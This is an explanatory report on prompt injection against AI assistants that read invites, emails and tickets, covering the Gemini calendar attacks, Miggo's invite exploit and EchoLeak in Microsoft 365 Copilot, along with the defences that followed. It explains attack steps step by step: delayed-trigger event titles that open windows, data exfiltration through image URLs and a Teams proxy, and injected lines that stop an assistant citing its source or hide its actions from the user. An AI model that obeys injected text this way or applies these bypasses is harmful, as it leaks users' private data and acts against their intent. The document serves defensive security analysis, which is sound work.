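# When an AI agent's main input is also the way to attack it: invites, emails, tickets, bug reports and reviews

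## How an agent's main input can carry instructions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending an email, deleting a file, buying something or running code. Many agents are built to read text that other people send. Some summarise the day's meetings from calendar invites or sort an inbox. Others answer support tickets, fix software from bug reports, or judge reviews and job applications. Anyone who can send such text can also put instructions in it, and the agent sometimes carries them out with its owner's permissions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is hard to prevent in these agents because the attack arrives in the same text that the owner wants the agent to read.

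### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "What is on my calendar today?" The developer has already supplied a system prompt, which contains standing instructions on what product the model belongs to and how to behave, and a description of each tool. According to *Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the important parts of a tool's description are its name, its arguments and a plain-language note on its purpose, because the model uses them to determine whether to call the tool.

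The software then joins everything into the context, the single sequence of text that the model reads before it answers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes how this works. Each message starts as a separate entry with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. A template converts the entries into one sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes, with special markers to show where each message begins. All the model does with the context is predict what comes next, one token at a time.

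For the calendar question, the model will probably continue with a tool call, since the context holds no events yet. It writes a short piece of structured text that names the calendar tool and today's date. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the surrounding program recognises the request, queries the calendar, adds the events to the end of the conversation as more text, and runs the model again on the longer conversation. The model can then write an answer or another tool call. The loop continues until the model marks its turn as finished.

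Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the loop in one line:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, either a tool call or a message to the user, and f is the model. The action is sampled from the model's predictions given the user's prompt p, the memory Mₜ (which includes the system prompt), and the trajectory Trₜ₋₁, which records every earlier action and its result. The trajectory contains the calendar events, including whatever the sender of an invite typed into its title or description, so every later action depends partly on the sender's words. The formula has no separate input for who wrote each sentence. The markers between messages carry that information, but only as more tokens in the same sequence.

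Suppose one event's description includes, below the agenda, an instruction to forward the day's schedule to an outside address. The model processes that line the same way as the user's question. Developers have trained it to follow instructions, so it may respond with a call to the email tool, which the program will run like any other. Models lack "a hard architectional isolation boundary between instructions and data", according to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks from a model's internal signals.

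Developers try to supply the missing boundary through training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. An assistant following this rule would mention or ignore the odd line in the invite, and would forward nothing. But the ranking is a learned tendency, and OpenAI writes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

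The rule also needs an exception. A user who asks a coding assistant to build a feature expects it to follow the project's README file and the relevant comments in the code, so OpenAI lets users delegate authority to such text, either explicitly or implicitly. The model therefore has to judge which requests from outside the user's message the user would want it to follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, identifies this as a gap in current agents, because following instructions found during a task is often desirable but no deterministic mechanism decides when it is safe.

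### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence into French but followed instructions in the sentence instead. Developers were building products the same way, by pasting a customer's text after a fixed prompt, and Willison compared the problem to SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

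Here, prompt injection means text from someone without authority over an agent that makes the agent do what that person wants. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the product. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. The customer is a legitimate user but has no authority over prices. In indirect injection, the text is in material that the agent reads while working for someone else. The victim is usually the user, who has asked for nothing unusual and may never see the injected text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes both kinds from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into producing output that its maker forbids.

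This definition depends on the word "authority". Some earlier researchers counted any piece of data that contained a prompt as an attack, and Siu and colleagues object that this ignores who wrote the prompt and what the user wanted. In their example, an instruction to delete a particular file could be part of a clean-up that the user ordered or an act of sabotage by a stranger. They call something an indirect injection only when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Calendar invites show why this narrower definition is needed. "Please bring last quarter's figures" is an instruction from an outsider, but an assistant should pass it on to the user rather than delete it. It might be wrong, though, for the assistant to gather the figures and send them to the organiser without being asked by the user.

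Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They built a mock assistant on GPT-4 with tools for search, email, an address book and memory. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding instructions in a web page open in the user's browser. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but it followed such prompts when they came from the page. In the email test, the mock assistant read a message containing malicious instructions, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded it to them, as a computer worm would.

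Greshake and colleagues' taxonomy separates passive delivery, in which the attacker plants text and waits for a system to retrieve it, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it. Invites, emails and tickets all allow active delivery, so an attacker can pick the target and does not have to rely on a search engine to find the right page. Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. Their mock tools returned prepared content, and their attack on a code-completion product was much less effective inside larger programs. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a later benchmark, InjecAgent (2024), in which GPT-4, now a very old model, was vulnerable 24 to 47% of the time.

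### Core input and incidental input

Any route that brings an outsider's text into the agent's context is an injection channel, and most agents have several. For example, an agent looking up train times may open a web page that someone has tampered with. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) concerns such web agents, which combine a developer's instructions with text from whatever pages they visit. Tool descriptions are another channel, because outside companies often write them and the software adds them to the context before the user asks for anything.

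Such text is incidental input, which the agent reads while doing something else, and a cautious developer can limit it. The train agent can be restricted to a list of approved sites, and someone can check each tool description once and then freeze it. Both measures make the product somewhat less convenient, but it still works.

Core input is the outside text that an agent's feature exists to process. A calendar assistant that is not allowed to read invites, for example, has little left to summarise. Whether an input is core depends on the feature, not the format. A web page is incidental to the train agent but core to a button labelled "summarise this page".

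Blocking the agent's core input is therefore not an option, and a more selective defence is needed. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing agents against injection, notes that the injected string arrives beside harmless data that the agent must read to finish the user's task, so the agent has to ignore the string and still use the data. Both may sit in the same field of the same invite. The attacker also does not need to break into anything. In the threat model of *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), the attacker cannot edit the system prompt or the user's prompt, and controls only part of what the agent's tools retrieve, such as an email or a comment on a shared project. A stranger can get that much control by sending the user an email.

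### A test for features that double as channels

Four conditions together mark out a feature whose main input is also a practical way to attack it.

- Outsiders can write to the input cheaply. If a message costs nothing to send, an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work.
- The agent must read it. The developer cannot drop the input without dropping the feature.
- It holds free text. A request needs room for words, which a date or a number does not offer.
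- The agent can act or decide while reading it. Without this, an injected instruction has little to set in motion.

"Decide" belongs in the last condition because an agent can do harm without any tools. The *Model Spec* describes a spam filter that may answer only yes or no, and a spam comment that includes a note to language models saying the comment is relevant. If the filter answers "no", the spammer has succeeded, even though the filter produced only one word.

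An email assistant meets all four conditions. Anyone who knows the address can write to it, its job is to read mail, a message can hold pages of prose, and the assistant may be able to reply, forward or delete. Some settings weaken a condition without removing it. For instance, a company could limit the assistant to mail from colleagues, which would make it harder for outsiders to reach but also much less useful.

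A thermostat reading does not meet the test. In Hugging Face's worked example, a temperature tool returns only the text "22". A home agent must read that value and may turn the heating down because of it, so two of the conditions hold. But an outsider would have to warm the sensor or break into the device to change the reading, and a two-digit number has no room for a request. A false reading could make the agent set the heating wrongly and leave the house cold, but it could not redirect the agent to the owner's email.

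Every tool result reaches the model as text, so the protection comes from the program that guarantees the device's reading is a number. If the manufacturer added a "status note" that guests could edit from their phones, the reading could carry instructions from them, much as an invite can.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that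 file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its owner and its user, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. An agent that reads invites is in the same position, because it has the user's permission to send mail and a stranger's text in an invite can supply the recipient.

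The compiler's output code in Hardy's story was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, an assistant that only summarises mail can do limited damage, but it becomes far more dangerous once a developer lets it send mail. Hardy also explains that checking for forbidden file names would not have helped, because some users might have legitimate reasons to write to that directory. In the same way, users sometimes want an assistant to forward a schedule to an outside address.

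Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to agents. He favoured capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the debugging file, and the compiler would write there on the user's authority alone, so the write could not reach the billing file. An agent could do something similar only if it were clear whose words had led to each action. Siu and colleagues call this instruction attribution and treat it as an idealised function that real systems may only approximate.

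### The lethal trifecta

Willison offers a simpler check for whether an agent is open to data theft. It is vulnerable when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send the private data out, which security people call exfiltration. Even a request for a web page or an image can carry stolen text in its URL, and so can a link that the user clicks.

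Someone building a general-purpose agent can remove whichever of the three elements is easiest to do without: private data, untrusted content or a way to send data out. When a feature's main input is untrusted, removing that input would remove the feature, so only the other two elements can be removed. Private data often comes with the same tool, because an inbox holds a stranger's message next to a password reset, and a calendar holds a stranger's invite next to a medical appointment. Willison points out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that one database connector can supply all three elements, though a read-only setting removes the way to send data out.

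Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such attacks between 2023 and 2025. He writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This is harder when an agent's job includes replying to strangers, as a support agent's does. It also prevents only data theft. An assistant that can't send anything to anyone may still delete tomorrow's meetings because an invite contained an instruction to do so.

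## Calendar invites: Google's Gemini assistant

In *Invitation Is All You Need* (August 2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Google's Gemini assistant, which shares its name with the company's main family of language models. The assistant can read a person's email and calendar, control devices in the home and open apps on an Android phone. Using only the titles of calendar events, they opened a window in an apartment, started a video call and leaked the names of the user's appointments. They also deleted a user's meetings, which was one of the milder attacks. Greshake and colleagues had run their email attack on a mock assistant, but Nassi and colleagues attacked products that Google's customers were using.

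### Why an invite suits an attacker

The attacker needs the victim's email address but no expertise in AI. A Google Calendar setting controls whether invitations are added from everyone, only from senders the user knows, or only after the user responds to the email. With the first option, a stranger's event appears on the calendar without the user accepting it. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, notes that Google Calendar often adds invites on arrival, and that people expect this for flights and ticket bookings. Microsoft 365's default settings can also put an invite on a calendar before the user accepts it, according to AdminDroid's *How to prevent calendar phishing attacks in Microsoft 365*.

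Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. Google also warns that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which gives people a reason to avoid it. The option does little against an attacker the victim knows. The researchers' examples include a boss or spouse who wants to find out where the victim is, and a former friend who wants to get into the victim's apartment.

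Once the event is on the calendar, Gemini reads it when the victim asks a question such as "What are my next events?", even if the victim never opens it. Many people check their schedule several times a day, and the attacker can also date the event for a week the victim is likely to ask about. Sending the same invite to a thousand more people takes almost no extra work.

An invite is therefore easy to send, has room for free text and reaches an assistant that has to read it. The harm it can cause depends on what the assistant is able to do, and Gemini had a wide range of capabilities.

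### From an event title to an open window

Gemini's design included a safeguard against this kind of attack. A central model, the orchestrator, planned the work and handed tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email, the home and the phone's apps. Only the orchestrator could launch an agent, so the calendar agent could not call the home agent directly. Each agent kept its context private and passed back only its output.

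But the calendar agent is supposed to pass back a list of event titles. The attack on the window used this in four steps.

1. The attacker sent an invite with an instruction in the title, where the name of the meeting would normally go.
2. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events. The orchestrator launched the calendar agent, which fetched the events and returned them, including the attacker's title.
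3. The title was now in the orchestrator's context. Its wording imitated a request from the user and set a condition: Gemini should open the window when the user next wrote something like "thank you".
4. The user thanked Gemini for the list. The orchestrator read the conversation again, treated the condition as met and launched the home agent, which opened the window.

The attack got around the safeguard by delaying the action until the user sent a new message. The calendar agent never launched anything, and the orchestrator called the home agent only while answering that new message. A check that looked for suspicious actions only while Gemini was reading the calendar would have missed the attack. The title stayed in the conversation, where it could influence every later step, as any tool result can. Gemini included the strange title in its reply, so an attentive user might have noticed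 it, but someone listening to or skimming a list of meetings has little reason to treat an odd entry as dangerous.

When Google added home control to Gemini in November 2024, it kept the assistant from performing some actions on gates, cameras, locks and doors (Willison, 2024). But a burglar can use an internet-connected window just as well as a door, and Nassi and colleagues opened one. They used the same method to turn on a boiler and the lights.

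On Android phones, the injected title could also make Gemini control other apps. In one test, when the user thanked Gemini, the phone joined a Zoom meeting and streamed video to the attacker. In others, the phone opened a web page, which revealed its approximate location through its IP address, or started a download. To steal calendar data, the researchers sent two invites. One made Gemini write the titles of the user's meetings into a web address, and the other made it open that address, which sent the titles to a server that logged them.

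### Fourteen scenarios and their ratings

The full study covers 14 scenarios in five classes. It includes three Gemini assistants (the web version, the mobile app and Google Assistant) and three attack routes (invites, emails and shared documents). The table gives the risk ratings that Nassi and colleagues assigned before any new defences.

| Class | How it works | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
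| Short-term context poisoning | The text changes Gemini's replies during one session | Phishing (very high), abusive replies (high), spam (medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The text enters Gemini's saved memory and affects later sessions | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The text makes an agent misuse its own tools | Deleting or adding events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Text that one agent reads sets off another agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
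| Automatic app invocation | The text makes Gemini open another app on the phone | Streaming video (critical), leaking emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical), leaking meetings (very high), finding the user's location (high), downloading a file (medium) |

The researchers did not stage all 14 separately. They left out the memory attack because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already demonstrated it on Gemini. They inferred the phishing risk from their spam test, in which Gemini recommended an investment and supplied a link. They described the worm as a possible extension of the email theft.

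To rate the scenarios, the researchers adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars that combines an attack's impact with its likelihood. They scored impact from negligible to critical in four areas: safety, privacy, money and disruption to what the user is doing. Opening a window scored critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the user at home, and severe for safety, because a burglar could get in. It scored minor for disruption, since the user can close the window, and negligible for money. The overall impact was critical, the worst of the four scores.

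Likelihood depended on six factors: the attacker's equipment, expertise, knowledge of the target, preparation time and window of opportunity, and how much the victim had to do. A computer science graduate with a laptop could prepare one of these invites in less than a day, and the victim only had to ask an ordinary question. Every scenario therefore scored "very likely" except phishing, which scored "likely" because the victim also had to type in a password or card number. Likelihood varied so little that the differences between the final ratings came mostly from impact.

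Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk. But they rate ten of their 14 scenarios in that range, which is 71%. The difference may come from counting the video attack twice, since they ran it through both an invite and an email.

The percentage also depends on the researchers' judgment. They ran the attacks on their own accounts and rated the risks themselves, and other raters could reasonably disagree with some of the results. For example, they rated abusive replies as a higher risk than deleted meetings. None of the six likelihood factors is a measured success rate, so "very likely" describes how easy an attack is to launch, not how often Gemini obeyed or how many people have suffered such an attack. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described indirect prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly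 rare" but difficult to defend against. Still, the demonstrations show that ordinary text in an invite was enough to control a widely used product.

### Google's fixes

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop defences, and put them in place before the researchers disclosed the attacks publicly that August. In a statement, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of the attacks working on Google's assistants.

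Google described three main changes, which act at different points in the attack:

- Gemini now asks the user to approve potentially risky operations, including ones that control devices, cross from one app to another or involve data from Gmail, Calendar and Google's other work apps. This could stop the window attack at the last step, provided that the user reads the request before approving it.
- Stricter handling of links removes suspicious web addresses, which makes it harder to send data out inside one.
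- Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise malicious instructions, try to filter out the injected text before it can influence Gemini.

Google reran the original attacks and many variations to check that the defences worked. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists two more layers of defence: reminders in the prompt to keep the model on the user's task, and notifications to users when Gemini has blocked something. Google also trained its Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks.

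Nassi and colleagues then rated the risks again with defences in place. Six scenarios fell to medium, four to low and four to very low. The impact scores did not change, because a successful attack, such as opening a window, would be as dangerous as before. The ratings fell only because the researchers lowered the likelihood from "very likely" to "unlikely". They reasoned that an attacker would now need expertise in AI, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of work.

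This lower rating is a forecast, because the researchers did not report trying to break the new defences. It also assumes protections that they proposed themselves, which only partly overlap with Google's list. One proposal is to run each request twice, with and without the outside data, and ask the user for confirmation if the results differ. If Gemini would open a window only when the calendar is included, something in the calendar is probably responsible. The test suits questions about the schedule, since answering them should never require opening a window. It would be less useful for a request such as "accept any invites from my manager", where the right action depends on what the invites contain.

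### Miggo's attack through the event description

In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that a calendar invite could still make Gemini leak details of private meetings. Its researchers put an instruction in the event's description, which Gemini reads along with the title, time and attendees. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) says the instruction had no effect until the user asked a routine question about their schedule. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) gives "am I free on Saturday?" as an example of such a question.

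To answer, Gemini loaded the relevant events, including the attacker's. It then followed the instruction in that event's description, summarising the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and creating a new event with the summary in its description. It told the user only that Saturday was "a free time slot", a plausible answer that gave no sign of its other actions.

The attacker could read the summary only if they could see the new event. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, wrote that it was visible in "many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE wrote "some". Workplaces often let colleagues see one another's calendars, so the attack was probably most dangerous there. A person who shared their calendar with no one would have been much safer, at least from this version.

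Several of Google's earlier defences largely did not apply. The stolen data never went into a web address, so the handling of suspicious links was irrelevant, and the attack involved no second app or smart-home device. The calendar alone supplied all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, the attacker's text, and a way to get the data out through a shared event.

The text was also hard for a classifier to recognise as an attack, because it contained requests that users often make, to summarise their meetings and create an event. Eliyahu called it "syntactically innocuous, meaning it was plausible as a user request". He contrasts it with older attacks on software, which tend to contain strings of code that a filter can look for. This request was harmful because of who had written it and where the summary would end up, neither of which is apparent from the wording. Eliyahu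 told the news site BleepingComputer that the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the 2025 study, according to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026).

SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Google confirmed and fixed the flaw. Android Authority mentions "new protections" but does not describe them.

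Nassi and colleagues expected that beating a full set of defences would take months and specialised hardware. That forecast now looks optimistic, because Miggo succeeded with a few plausible sentences. Miggo's result is only a partial test, however, since Google may not have adopted every defence they had in mind. They proposed, for example, that Gemini ask permission whenever the same agent uses a second tool within one turn. Miggo's attack needed Gemini to read the calendar and then write to it, so this rule should have produced a warning.

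The rule would be a nuisance, though, for chores that people want an assistant to handle. "Find a free hour on Thursday and book it" also requires Gemini to read the calendar and then write to it. Google's help page, *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*, describes a lighter check, in which Gemini adds the event and shows a notification with an "Undo" button. That works well for a meeting booked at the wrong time, but it protects much less against a leak, because the attacker may have read the event before the user removes it.

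Eliyahu recommends systems that track where each piece of data came from and whose intention an action serves. This is close to the instruction attribution that Siu and colleagues regard as an ideal. A system that did this reliably would detect that the request to create an event came from an invite, and that the user had asked only about Saturday. Another option is to set the permitted actions before the model reads any event.

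Researchers have found similar weaknesses in other inputs to Google's assistants. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that SafeBreach got instructions into Gemini through message notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and that Google patched the flaw in November 2025. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) records a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, a separate assistant for companies, that could have exposed their email, calendars and documents. Google fixed it before anyone reported harm.

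### Invites that outlast their emails

Criminals began sending malicious invites on a large scale in 2026. These campaigns target people, not AI assistants. The invite typically leads to a fake Microsoft sign-in page, where the victim types in a password.

Zorz (2026) reports in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* that the security company Check Point saw a few thousand such emails in April, more than 118,000 in September and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. The daily rate in those two weeks was about 13 times September's. Check Point's researchers found that the emails targeted more than 40,000 organisations, according to Waqas (2026) in *Fake Calendar Invites Target 40,000 Firms in Microsoft Credential Theft*.

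Sublime Security, another email security company, recorded about 13 times as many malicious invites in August as in July, and then about 15 times as many in the first half of September as in all of August. Fadilpašić (2026), *Keep seeing strange meetings and events in your calendar?*, gives a headline figure of 33,000% growth since May, but percentages like these are so large partly because there were few malicious invites in the spring. Both companies sell protection against such attacks and can count only the email they see, but they are separate companies and both found a very steep rise.

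The surge matters for AI assistants because an invite arrives in both the inbox and the calendar, and a security product that quarantines the email may leave the event in place. Mark Morris, an engineer at Sublime, wrote that there was "a non-zero chance" of this, since email and calendars use different protocols. Sublime Security's *5 email security trends from 2025* goes further, stating that the major email providers add the event by default even when a filter has caught the email. The security company Fortra found the same problem in a campaign of fake domain-renewal notices, where the meeting and its reminders remained active until someone permanently deleted the original item.

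A person puzzled by the leftover event might click its link. An assistant asked about the day's schedule would read the event's title and description, so an injected instruction in either could reach the model even though the company's email filter had already judged the message malicious. The assistant would not have that verdict unless it was also passed to the calendar.

Ordinary administrative steps would reduce the number of strangers' events that an assistant reads. Zorz advises security teams to check that their products scan calendar entries as well as inboxes, and that removing a malicious email also removes its event. After Miggo's report, Techlicious recommended changing the setting that adds invitations automatically. Neither recommendation helps with an invite that the user has accepted, or one from a colleague whose account an attacker has taken over, because the assistant is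 supposed to read those.

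## Emails: Microsoft 365 Copilot and hidden text in phishing messages

Email assistants have the same weakness as calendar assistants, but an email has more room for text and is usually stored alongside more private data. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee, who did not have to open it. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim made it public that June. In October 2026, two email security companies reported phishing messages in which criminals had hidden instructions for AI.

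### How Copilot finds an email

Gemini could answer a question about the day's schedule by loading a handful of events. A mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, too many to give a model for every question, so Copilot first searches for material that seems relevant and adds it to the context. The model then writes its answer from that. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. According to Aim's own account, Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, one question can bring in emails, stored files, pages from internal websites and Teams chats.

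Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can send an email to the mailbox it searches. The attacker then needs Copilot to retrieve that email. Many RAG systems choose passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The software computes one list for the question and one for each stored passage, then picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. A common measure is cosine similarity:

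similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the lists for the question and the passage, treated as arrows in a space with many dimensions. The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they point further apart. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, so Ravia assumes a system of this kind for simplicity.

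In such a system, an email on one subject will turn up for only a few questions, and the researchers wanted theirs to turn up for many. They first considered altering characters at random. A language model can probably still understand text altered this way, but in a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the changes lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7. Two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science, scored higher than that. But the researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not work out which changes would help.

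They used a simpler method, writing one long email that the software would divide into passages. Each passage was presented as a guide to a different workplace subject, such as taking leave, and contained the same instructions. Ravia reports that this was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email when asked about various topics, but does not say how often it worked.

Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to click on anything, but the victim does have to ask Copilot a question. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack starts when the victim asks about something the email mentions, such as the company's leave policy. Employees routinely ask such questions and have no reason to expect a stranger's email to affect the answer. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals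 broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, instead describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind and had placed safeguards at several points. Aim's researchers found a way past each of them.

The first was a classifier meant to detect prompt injection in incoming text. The researchers worded their email as a request to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect, though not impossible. Prompt injections vary widely in subject, tone and language, and there are few good collections of real ones for training a classifier. Miggo's calendar attack later succeeded for much the same reason.

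Once Copilot had retrieved the email to answer a question, it followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and attach it to the attacker's web address. Copilot could not send email by itself, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information. The data therefore had to leave through the answer on the employee's screen. If the answer contained a link to that address, clicking it would send the stolen text to the attacker's server.

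A filter was supposed to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, the simple formatting language Copilot uses. The researchers had Copilot write the link another way. The employee would still have needed to click it, so the researchers then had Copilot produce an image, which a browser requests as soon as it displays the page. The filter had the same gap for images.

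The last barrier was the content security policy on Copilot's web page, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft addresses were, so the researchers looked for a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar service in Teams worked without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which forwarded the request, with the stolen data inside it, to the attacker's server.

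Copilot normally mentions its sources, which might have led the employee back to the email. The researchers prevented this by adding a line that asked the reader not to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context at that moment. This included the whole chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved, but not the rest of the company's documents.

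### Ordinary web flaws and flaws from reading mail

Two of these gaps were ordinary web flaws. Filters that missed a variant format and trusted services that would fetch any address existed long before language models, and both flaws have known remedies. Microsoft could extend the filter to cover the other link format and restrict what the Teams service fetches. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips such links and embedded images from incoming external content.

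The other weaknesses came from letting Copilot read mail at all. The classifier had to separate malicious requests from normal ones by their wording. The search placed a stranger's message next to internal files, and the model acted on the message regardless of who wrote it. Microsoft could not remove these weaknesses by correcting a line of code, because finding relevant emails and using them is what Copilot is for.

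Fixing the web flaws stops this particular theft, but a stranger's email can still enter Copilot's context and influence its answer. For example, an attacker could try to make Copilot show an employee false information about the company's bank details, which doesn't require getting any data out.

Reddy and Gujral assess eight defences against the steps of the attack. They expect four to stop the automatic leak: a list of permitted web addresses, a stricter content security policy, a proxy that loads only approved images, and human approval when external content is involved. The first three act on web addresses and the requests sent to them, after the model has followed the email's instructions. Labelling external text as untrusted should help earlier in the attack, but they don't expect it to stop the leak.

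These are predictions, although a note on the comparison refers to "our tests". Reddy and Gujral state elsewhere that they ran no experiments and did not reproduce the attack. One of their verdicts also conflicts with their text. In the comparison, they list answering from internal sources by default as a failure against the automatic leak, but in the text they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, since an email that never enters the context cannot direct the model.

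### The fix and the severity score

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned before they found the flaw, which they reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found more problems in May. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on June 11. Gruss considered five months a very long time for such a fix. He said this was partly because the flaw was new and it took time to involve and educate the right teams at Microsoft.

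The flaw's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Its record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows two severity scores: 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores are based on an attack that is easy to carry out over a network, needs no account or help from the victim, and causes a serious loss of confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because the company judged that the attack could also alter data to a small degree and affect components beyond the flawed one.

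No one has produced evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the problem before any customers were affected. Three days after disclosure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded exploitation as "none" in the GCVE entry. Victims would have noticed little, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that no attacks happened. Microsoft's records are probably better evidence, because any stolen data would have had to pass through one of its services.

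### "LLM scope violation"

Aim's researchers proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for what they had found. Ravia defines it as instructions from an untrusted source making a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. An email from outside the organisation has low privileges, so it should not be able to make the model use internal data. Ravia compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it. The compiler in Hardy's story of the confused deputy had a similar problem.

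Ravia argues that a precise name can lead to a precise defence. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Once they had singled out overflows in a region called the stack, they could design a specific protection, in which the program places a known value in memory and later checks whether anything has overwritten it.

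In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary with the same title as Aim's account, Willison (2025) doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own term. He considers EchoLeak another case of the lethal trifecta, with the same cause as the data thefts before it. Ravia would reply that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or file, or could take only limited data. Those differences make EchoLeak more dangerous, but it is still the same kind of attack.

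Willison is right about the mechanism, but the term suggests a useful change of approach. A classifier has to judge whether an email looks malicious, and EchoLeak's email did not. A rule about scope depends only on where the email came from and what data it is about to be combined with, and the software has both pieces of information before the model reads anything.

Reddy and Gujral describe how a company could apply such a rule. The software would sort sources by how far the company trusts them and answer each question from one level only. It would use internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it. Copilot would then answer a question about leave from the company's own policy, without using the attacker's email.

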